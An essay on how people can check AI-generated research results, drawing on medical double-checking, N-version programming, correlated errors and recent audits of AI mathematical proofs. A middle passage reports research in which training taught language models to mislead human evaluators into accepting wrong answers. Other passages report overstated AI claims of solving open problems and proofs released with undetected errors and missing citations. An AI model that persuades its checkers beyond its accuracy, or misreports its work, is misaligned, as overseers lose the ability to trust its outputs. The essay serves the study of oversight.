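Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors for these doses. Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* reports 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 single-checked doses, most of them minor. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to more than 133 hours of nurses' time a day across the hospital, at a cost of $2.7 million a year.

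Thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether such checks work. The hospital's experience does show that staff can follow a rule almost perfectly on paper while leaving out the part that is supposed to make it effective. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses depart from such rules, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and some nurses' belief that the check is unnecessary. According to the review, a record of a completed check does not mean that anyone checked independently.

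Checks that nurses chose to make had better results. The hospital left double-checking optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses double-checked 26% of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the rest. People may check more attentively when they have a reason to worry. The nurses who asked for a second check may also have been more careful already, and observation alone cannot separate these explanations.

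Reviewers disagree about the wider evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* covers 13 studies and finds insufficient evidence of a benefit. In response, PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* points out that seven of these studies tested for a link between double-checking and errors, and all seven found fewer errors with double-checking. It acknowledges that some had weak methods. It also describes a harmful second check, in which a more experienced nurse talked a less experienced colleague out of acting on a suspected error.

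Simulations avoid some of these problems, because researchers can plant errors and assign nurses to a method. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses detected more errors than one. In another simulation, with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, nurses who worked alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently caught 78%. If each nurse in a pair had missed 34% of the errors and their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only about 12% (0.34 × 0.34), and the pairs would have caught about 88%.

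Reduced effort explains part of the shortfall. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught fewer errors as the first checker in a pair than they did alone, and working in pairs brought them no significant benefit. Among more experienced nurses, working in pairs raised the detection rate from 63% to 83%. People who supervise machines can also put in less effort when they have a partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in a simulated chemical plant, where people verifying an automated system's decisions checked fewer of them when they worked with someone else. In one of the experiments, two people together checked no more decisions than one person did alone.

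A laboratory that required re-derivation could easily end up with primed checks too. A researcher with forty AI results to check might read each proof, write out the main steps in her own words, and sign a form saying she had re-derived it. To get blind re-derivations, the laboratory could withhold the AI's argument until she had submitted her own. It could also avoid telling her that a colleague was re-deriving the same result, so that neither relied on the other.

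### How far the results apply to research arguments

Doses and data entries are easier to compare than most arguments. If one nurse calculates 180 milligrams and another calculates 120, they know that at least one of them is wrong. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ on every line, so mathematicians can compare only the statements they have proved.

The kinds of error also differ. Typing data twice removes almost all random slips, and an AI's proof may well contain similar slips, such as a wrong sign or a miscopied index. Redoing the calculation should expose most of them. A missing assumption is more like an unclear sentence in a medical article, which two careful people can misunderstand in the same way. The extraction experiments are probably a better guide to such cases than the typing experiment. In those experiments, redoing the work removed few or no errors beyond those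 that checking removed.

It is also unclear who should do the work. In one experiment that Mathes and colleagues summarise, people with little, moderate and long experience of data extraction all made errors in about a quarter of their entries. In the simulation, only the experienced nurses benefited from a second check. Re-deriving a new theorem blind takes much more skill than either task, and many people who could follow an AI's proof could not find one themselves. They can only read the proof or re-derive it with guidance, and none of the medical experiments compares those two.

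Finally, the people who redid the work usually spent more time on it. Buscemi's independent pair took 49 minutes longer, and a checker given that extra time might have caught as many errors. The same problem affects any comparison between a reviewer who reads a paper for two hours and a mathematician who spends three weeks re-deriving its main theorem. A fair test would plant errors in AI-written arguments, ask some experts to read them and others to re-derive the results blind, and give everyone the same number of hours. If the readers caught as many errors, a laboratory that cared only about errors could have its staff spend more time reading instead of re-deriving results.

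## When the second derivation repeats the first one's mistake

A re-derivation exposes an error only if the person's result differs from the AI's. If the AI and the person both forget that three chords can meet at one point, they will agree on a false formula, and their agreement will make other people trust it more. A second derivation is therefore most useful when its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

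### How correlation weakens a second check

Suppose two checks each miss a share p of errors, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, r is 0. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, r is 1. The chance that both miss a given error is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.3 and r = 0, both checks miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors. With r = 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 10.5%, so both miss 19.5%. With r = 1, both miss 30%, and the second check catches no errors that the first one missed.

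The second check therefore catches a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of the errors that the first one missed. In the example, that is 70% when r = 0 but only 35% when r = 0.5. The same formula applies to two derivations if p is the chance that each one contains a particular mistake. The results of the simulation with 82 nurses correspond to an r of about 0.47, partly because of reduced effort.

Two people can make correlated errors without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this mathematically for computer programs, based on the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that half of the errors in a manuscript are easy, so that each reader has a 5% chance of missing any one of them, and half are hard, with a 55% chance. The average miss rate is 30%. Two readers working independently will both miss 0.25% of the easy errors and 30.25% of the hard ones, or about 15% overall, rather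 than the 9% expected if all errors were equally hard. An error that the first reader missed is probably a hard one, so the second reader is more likely than average to miss it too.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to make software extremely reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's output. Early advocates assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

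Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

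Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two versions to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail. If the failures had been independent, about 127 inputs would have caused two or more versions to fail, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One concerned testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which will be 0° or 180° if they do. More than one student forgot one of the two cases, a mistake like forgetting that three chords can meet. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers.

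Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Shared teaching is a less likely explanation for the common faults, because the ones they first analysed all involved versions from both universities. They also suggested that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, the mistakes left in an AI's result after many checks may be mostly ones that a person would repeat.

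Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result for years. They objected that the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had written the programs casually and tested them too little, and they pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the Los Angeles team had never tested whether failures were independent. That team's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

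Knight and Leveson made the stronger case about independence, but one of the objections matters for re-derivation. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, pointed out that versions that fail together produce a wrong majority only if their outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that must produce an answer still fails if most of its versions are wrong in different ways. Someone comparing two derivations has an easier task, because two different wrong answers still reveal a problem. The figure of 1,255 may therefore overstate how often a comparison would miss an error.

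The extra versions also reduced failures. On average, a single version failed on about 0.07% of inputs and a group of three on about 0.004%. Knight and Leveson argued against calculating reliability as if the failures were independent, but they never claimed that people should stop using several versions.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote programs in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Of these 48, 27 never failed on a million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

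The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, made in many versions, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them.

Switching to another company's AI helped only a little. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of versions in which both had failed at least once. Of the pairs from the same agent system, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of the pairs from different systems. Majority voting among three versions still lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, mostly by outvoting a few very bad versions. Voting could not help when two of the three made the same mistake, and some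 groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### Changing the method as well as the person

If errors are correlated because people who work the same way find the same things hard, a second person should work in a different way. Littlewood and Miller showed mathematically, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, that using different development methods lowers the chance that software versions fail together.

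*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same reasoning to finding faults in a single program. Its data came from an experiment in which computer science students examined two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested the programs by running them. Readers missed 43% of the faults on average and testers missed 48%.

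From these results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that two people would both miss. Two readers would both miss 24.4% of the faults, and two testers 30.6%. A reader and a tester would both miss only 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if their misses were unrelated. Readers and testers tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of readers missed, while 81% of readers missed another that 28% of testers missed.

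So a second proof may not be the best check on the chord formula. A mathematician who looks for a proof will probably count one crossing for every four points, as the AI did. If she instead wrote a short program to count the regions for many arrangements of points, she would find the missing condition when the program reached six evenly spaced points. Her errors would be less like the AI's, though she would learn less about why the formula works.

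### When honest analysts disagree

Studies of data analysis have found the opposite problem, where independent analysts disagree even though none of them has made an obvious mistake. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for players with dark skin) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

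The data left many reasonable choices open, such as whether to account for a player's position or the league he played in. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of such factors. Neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work readily explained the spread of results.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found similar disagreement in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). They asked 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams analysed the scans the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably, even among teams whose intermediate results were very similar.

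AI systems can disagree in this way too. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents different personas made them report divergent and often opposite conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams with different ideologies. Prior beliefs seem to have mattered much more there than in the red card study, perhaps because immigration is more political.

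A person who re-analyses an AI's data may therefore get a different estimate without either of them having made a mistake. If she follows the AI's analysis plan exactly, as the second programmer does in a drug trial, she adopts every questionable choice in it. She has to make her own choices to find out how much the conclusion depends on the AI's.

### What a failed re-derivation can prove

In mathematics, a counterexample is conclusive, as six evenly spaced points are for the chord formula, but only if it contradicts what the AI actually claimed. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an objection to an OpenAI proof in quantum information that was based on a misread formula. A bar over a symbol in the manuscript showed that a probability referred to failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the symbol appeared to mean the probability of success. The objection was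 plausible for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after they looked at the typeset page.

Failing to find a proof is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose 90% of an AI's theorems are true. A mathematician who hasn't seen the AI's proofs proves 60% of the true theorems and, through her own mistakes, "proves" 5% of the false ones. If she succeeds, the chance that the theorem is true rises from 90% to 99%. If she fails, it falls only to 79%, because she also fails to prove 40% of the true theorems.

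These figures depend heavily on her not sharing the AI's mistakes. If the same tempting error would lead her to "prove" half of the false theorems, a successful derivation raises the chance that the theorem is true to only about 92%. Her weeks of work would then have added almost nothing, and she couldn't tell this from her own proof.

### How people lose their independence from an AI

A person can lose their independence by seeing the answer. Suppose the mathematician draws six evenly spaced points by hand. Her three long diagonals will probably not meet at a single point, leaving a tiny triangle in the middle. If she knows that the AI's formula gives 31, she is likely to count the triangle and move on. If she doesn't know what to expect, she has more reason to wonder whether the triangle is real. The influence of a number someone has already seen is called anchoring.

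Even someone who re-derives a result without seeing the original derivation can repeat its mistake, because she still sees the claim. For a calculation, a colleague could give her only the question, such as "How many regions do the chords make?", without the formula. Withholding the answer is harder for a theorem, because the statement is the answer. The colleague could instead give her two versions, one with an extra condition and one without, and ask which is true.

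A fluent argument can also persuade people of something false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but not better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

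Those models are now more than two years old, so the figures should not be applied to current ones. The evaluators were also short of time, unlike a mathematician who spends weeks on a proof. Still, the experiment shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, even if nobody intends it. Re-derivation protects a person from this kind of persuasion only when it is blind rather than guided.

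The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett worry about a more general false confidence. In an interview about their 2024 *Nature* paper for Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, they warn that AI may lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. One example is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people assume they understand something because someone around them does. They also cite research in which students who answered questions with an AI assistant overestimated how well they knew the subject.

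Writing out a derivation without looking at the AI's pages is a good remedy for this illusion, because someone who does not understand a step will usually get stuck there. It works less well soon after reading, when the reader may remember the step without understanding it. Changing the problem slightly would be a better test. For example, someone who has only memorised the chord argument will have trouble saying how many regions disappear when four chords meet at one point.

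Crockett also argues that people with many different backgrounds are more likely to spot false assumptions, and that relying on a few AI models could spread one error through a field. The N-version experiments support the second point better than the first, because students at two universities made many of the same mistakes despite their different backgrounds.

Finally, a person may let an AI do the re-derivation. A researcher who is stuck on a lemma can ask a chatbot for help, and it may well suggest the same step as the first AI. If she accepts the suggestion, her proof looks like independent human work, but that step comes from an AI whose output is correlated with the first one's. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish between being independent of the project that produced a proof and being independent of AI. Some later papers that support OpenAI's results acknowledge substantial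 help from AI.

### Choosing between blind and guided re-derivation

Blind re-derivation keeps a person's reasoning independent of the AI's, but many people who attempt it will never reach an answer. Far more people can complete a guided re-derivation, but they are more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. The correlation formula shows how these two effects can balance.

Suppose a first reader misses 30% of the errors in a set of AI results, and a second person then re-derives each result, also with a miss rate of 30%. If the second person works with guidance, she always finishes, but her misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first reader's. Together they miss

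0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 21.6% of the errors.

If she works blind, the correlation is only 0.2, and together they miss 13.2% of the errors in the results she finishes. In the results she gives up on, her work catches nothing and the first reader's 30% remains. If she finishes 40% of them, the overall figure is

0.4 × 13.2% + 0.6 × 30% ≈ 23.3%.

Guidance is then slightly better, but if she finishes more than half, working blind is better. The correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have a good estimate for research arguments, but the calculation shows why the choice should depend on the result being re-derived. Blind work suits a short lemma that most experts could prove. Very few people would finish a long proof with an unfamiliar central idea on their own, so guidance is the only realistic option there.

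Isolation also prevents people from clearing up misunderstandings with each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that Airbus used separately written software in several of its aircraft, but that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Similarly, a mathematician who cannot see the AI's work may misread the claim and lose weeks to a misunderstanding that the first page of that work would have corrected.

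A laboratory could combine the two methods by having her work blind for a fixed time, submit her work, and then receive one hint at a time. Everything she wrote before the first hint would be as independent as a blind re-derivation, and she would see only as much of the AI's argument as she needed. But the hint she needs most may be the step that contains the mistake. In the chord problem, the hint "count the crossings" would lead her to the formula within minutes, but it would probably also lead her to overlook the missing condition.

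## What happened when mathematicians checked AI proofs

In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that the model had taken the answers from the internet. *The Verification Problem* (Korbonits, 2026) recounts how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, publicly corrected the claim. A few months later, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several more Erdős problems. One of them was a question from a 2012 contest for selecting China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). The mathematics was right, so only someone who knew the literature, and not someone re-deriving the results, could have found that the problems had already been solved.

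AI systems have since settled many questions that really were open. Checks on these results have ranged from experts working through a whole proof to a computer verifying a proof that nobody has read.

### Results that people worked through

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with neighbouring points one fifth of a unit apart, every point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, because 12 whole-number moves have a length of 5 grid steps (four along the axes, and eight like three across and four up). That makes about 6n pairs. Other spacings give more, and the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays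 below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model constructed arrangements that exceed this bound for some ε, using number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions.

This time the announcement came with a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, who verified and explained the argument. They worked from the model's proof, so this was at most a guided re-derivation. Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. This was a second derivation, but it came from another AI, after the conjecture was already known to be false.

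Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 helped find. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how the map stretches small regions. In this example the determinant is always 1, and sending (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes the map. The conjecture states that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map. The counterexample is a map of degree 7 in three variables. Its determinant is a nonzero constant, but it sends different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

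Mathematicians can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and substituting the points, without knowing how Claude found the map. Other researchers verified it within a day in Isabelle, a proof assistant. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao calls it extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. His note also explains the counterexample, while the check only confirms that it is correct. Liu adds that experts care most about the two-variable case, which is still open.

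In August, Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced new Hadamard matrices, which could be checked in a similar way. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. The smallest size for which nobody had found one was 668 by 668. A computer can check that table almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Four other mathematicians then studied the structure of the new matrices.

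The clearest account of what people add when they re-derive an AI's result concerns matroids, which are abstract models of linear independence. Every matroid has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, and mathematicians conjectured in 2017 that these polynomials have only real roots. Liu and Ronnie Cheng gave the problem to Rethlas, a system in which one AI agent writes proofs and another checks them. Rethlas found a counterexample in about five hours.

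Cheng and Liu turned the AI's construction into a general method and gave it a geometric interpretation. They then used it to find a polynomial whose coefficients do not simply rise and then fall. If a polynomial's roots are all real, its coefficients must be log-concave, meaning that the square of each one is at least the product of its two neighbours. Log-concave coefficients can only rise and then fall. The polynomial therefore refuted both the original conjecture and a second one, which claimed log-concavity. The AI had answered the question it was given but had not connected its construction to the second conjecture, so checking its counterexample alone would not have refuted that conjecture. This account comes from one of the people involved, but it is specific.

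People have also combined rebuilding a proof with checking it by machine. In August, Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript, written by an internal version of Claude, that constructs a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question from 1947. One mathematician then wrote a self-contained exposition, and another formalised the proof in Lean.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

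On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki examined what human reviewers had established about them by 27 August. They read 18 reports on individual chapters of OpenAI's manuscript and did not set out to recheck the proofs themselves. They warn that 18 reports do not mean 18 independent reviewers. Three chapters had only one report each.

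The audit grades findings as confirmed errors, unresolved gaps, expository omissions (missing steps that a reader can supply) or incomplete verification. A confirmed error requires a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a reproducible counterexample.

The AI's chord argument contains a confirmed error, because six evenly spaced points are a counterexample. If the AI had stated the missing condition but not explained why each crossing adds a region, that would have been an expository omission.

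The audit also sorts the reviews into three classes by authorship. Class H is a review by a person with no disclosed use of generative AI, and class HA is a review by a person with disclosed AI help. In class AH, an AI led the analysis, and a person then checked it, adopted it and took responsibility for it. The auditors leave a report unclassified when the record is unclear, and they do not treat silence about AI as evidence that nobody used it. They do not say how many of the 18 reports fall into each class, so a reader cannot tell how much of the checking was independent of AI.

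The auditors confirmed no errors in any of the main results. Their one serious claim of an error, in the chapter on quantum information, was based on a lost overbar, and they withdrew it.

The depth of checking varied greatly. For the first chapter, a reviewer recalculated a central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, and got the same value as the manuscript, but did not re-derive all of the estimates behind the theorem. In the tenth chapter, the manuscript describes an optimisation as "direct" without showing the steps.

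Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's conjecture, raises the most doubt. The conjecture limits the volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point with whole-number coordinates in its interior. Neither of the two reviewers found an error. One asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify. The auditors graded this as incomplete verification. Lean has checked a proof of the formal statement, so the doubt is mainly about the written argument, which a mathematician would have to re-derive.

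Some of the best evidence came from people who used the results. Chapter 3 constructs a group that is not sofic, meaning that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. Francesco Fournier-Facio used the same technical criterion to find different examples, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom studied the mechanism and used it to build new ones. Anyone who gets new theorems out of a mechanism has to understand how it works and would probably run into any serious flaw, though this is not a line-by-line check.

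A later paper by Z. Song proves a stronger theorem than the one in Chapter 7. Both concern the closest vector problem, which asks for the lattice point nearest to a given target. OpenAI's theorem says that it is hard to find a lattice point whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance. For n = 100 million, that factor is about 1.05. Song raised the exponent to just below 1/8, which makes the factor almost 10. If an answer within a factor of 10 is hard to find, an answer within 5% must be hard to find too. So if the two theorems use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's implies OpenAI's, even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake.

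A related result may not confirm the exact claim in an AI proof. Chapter 4 refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture with an infinite family of groups. S. Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, independently found a pair of groups that also refutes it. The conjecture is therefore false even if OpenAI's proof is flawed, but nobody has reproduced the infinite family. For Ehrhart's conjecture, a later paper determines when the volume reaches its limit but does not confirm the limit itself.

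Sienicki and Sienicki took part in the reviewing they assess, and they used generative AI to organise and write the audit. They conclude only that the record does not show that people have reproduced all ten proofs.

Reviewers also found faults unrelated to correctness. In their reports on Chapter 5, they accept the proofs but ask that the manuscript say more clearly which methods were already known. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, by an expert reader, criticizes OpenAI's work on functions used to bound the density of sphere packings. OpenAI presents one step as the work's first innovation, although the step appeared in a 2016 paper that OpenAI does not cite. Lean cannot detect a missing citation, and neither can someone who re-derives the theorem without knowing the earlier paper.

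The same complaint came up when experts checked a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee objects that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on.

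### Errors that checkers found

The First Proof challenge was unusual because people had solved the problems before any AI tried them. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that on 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own current research and gave everyone about a week to solve them. OpenAI attempted all ten. After hearing from experts, the company said that at least five of its proofs were likely correct, but that one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Outside experts and other mathematicians online had criticised that proof. Google DeepMind's Aletheia did about as well, with a majority of assessors accepting six of its answers.

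On problems with known answers, about half of OpenAI's proofs held up, and the company's confidence in a proof did not reliably predict whether it was correct. Those models are now far behind the best, so that success rate is weak evidence about current systems, though the finding about confidence may stay relevant for longer.

OpenAI's much larger release of 6 October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at the time. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving the 719 that others have counted. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction on which the other two depended (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws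 three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Within days OpenAI had revised another fourteen.

These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that is a lower limit on the share with mistakes, because nobody could have read all the others in a few days. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an AI tool called OSVerify to check more thoroughly eleven OpenAI preprints that each claim to solve a central problem in their field. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The main conclusions survived after revision.

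OSVerify is based on the idea that a particular error is easier to confirm than to find. One AI agent, the proposer, splits a proof into halves and then quarters, and looks for possible errors in each part and in the whole. A second agent, the validator, takes one proposed error at a time and judges it repeatedly as not real, minor or substantial. If enough of its verdicts on any single error are "substantial", OSVerify rejects the proof. In the chord problem, the proposer might question whether different sets of four points always cross in different places. The validator would then have only that claim to check, and six evenly spaced points would be a counterexample.

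The eleven preprints, all of which were flawed, are different papers from those in the audit, so they do not contradict its finding of no confirmed error in ten main results. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, traces the eleven preprints to the October release. The subjects he mentions, such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and the trilinear Hilbert transform, are not among the ten August results.

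The two reports also count different things. The audit counts only main results that are in doubt, whereas OSVerify's count includes any nontrivial mistake in a paper. The eleven preprints would also do well by the audit's standard, since their main conclusions held. The August reviewers, who often checked only parts of a chapter, may have missed mistakes like those OSVerify found in October. Running OSVerify on the August manuscript would be an easy way to check.

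The eleven preprints were not a random sample of the release. They were on central problems, and papers on those are likely to be longer and harder than the rest. If the sample had been random, the share of papers in the release with such mistakes would very probably be above three quarters. Even allowing for the selection, a mathematician who rebuilds a result from this release will probably find something that needs fixing.

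### How much AI reviewers miss

Liu and two colleagues used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. An early draft contained a mistake that affected three places. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude and GPT models missed it, and Nie and colleagues say that people did too. OSVerify then found the mistake and suggested repairs. If each of the twelve rounds had independently had a 40% chance of missing it, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been about 1 in 60,000. Evidently, either the misses were correlated or the mistake was exceptionally hard to spot.

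In this case OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than some of the models that had failed. A different way of searching seems to have helped more than a stronger model. It also helped when Littlewood and colleagues paired readers of code with testers.

In another project, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof that two ways of constructing a basis give the same answer, and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors. OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the proof again.

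The tool's developers chose these successes, so they do not show how often it misses errors. Nie and colleagues tested that on proofs people had already labelled as valid or invalid. They used deliberately weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker, and allowed OSVerify to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs. On research problems from First Proof, OSVerify missed 42% of the 59 invalid proofs, while asking the same model for 16 verdicts and counting the votes missed 64%. On problems from the Putnam competition, OSVerify missed 30%. Further training of the validator reduced the miss rate to about 10% on the Putnam problems, but only to 38% on First Proof. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the team chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs it used for the test.

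Even a checker that misses this much can save people work. Let p be the share of proofs that are valid, m the miss rate and f the share of valid proofs that the tool wrongly rejects. For each valid proof that gets through, people have to review an average of

1 + (1 − p)m / (p(1 − f))

proofs. If one proof in ten is valid and f is 5%, voting leaves about seven proofs to review for each valid one, and OSVerify about five. People still have to do the final check on all of them.

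*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* gives some idea of how often AI proofs share mistakes, though in much easier mathematics. In its experiment on Euclid's *Elements*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proofs of all 465 propositions three times. An AI judge graded the proofs, and two human experts reviewed every proof it marked wrong and a sample of those that took a different route from Euclid's. The experts confirmed 9, 7 and 10 errors in the three runs.

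The paper describes these errors as incidental because no proposition went wrong in all three runs. However, four propositions went wrong in two runs, when about 0.5 would be expected if the errors were independent. The same model therefore repeated its own mistakes far more often than chance would predict, even though it started afresh each time. The AI judge found no errors by the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

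Checking citations can expose mistakes that checking the logic would miss. Rethlas, the system that found the matroid counterexample, also answered a question about algebraic groups that GPT-5.5 Pro had got wrong. Its proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Rethlas had to quote every result it cited in full, so it cited a survey on a mathematician's homepage instead. The survey's version of the theorem omits a fact the proof needs. An expert who knows the original theorem could easily miss this gap, because the omitted fact is true. Someone rebuilding the proof from its cited sources would get stuck there.

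### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every point where the function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the negative even numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, rather than a conventional paper.

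The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes further computer checks that confirmed both the original Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a wider family of functions. Misformalisation is a small risk here because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, and Mathlib had contained a statement of it for years. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was much shorter, at about 230,000 lines of Lean, but left more open to dispute.

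Very few people could say why the Riemann proof works. Alpöge guided the approach but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading the original proof at ten seconds a line would take about 24 years of full-time work.

A version posted on 25 November has 76,000 lines, which would take just over five weeks to read at the same speed. It also passed Rubinstein's checks. McBurnett's figure of a 58-fold reduction corresponds to about 290,000 lines, so it probably refers to a different version. Ten seconds is enough to read a line but rarely enough to understand it, and a shorter formal proof is not necessarily clearer.

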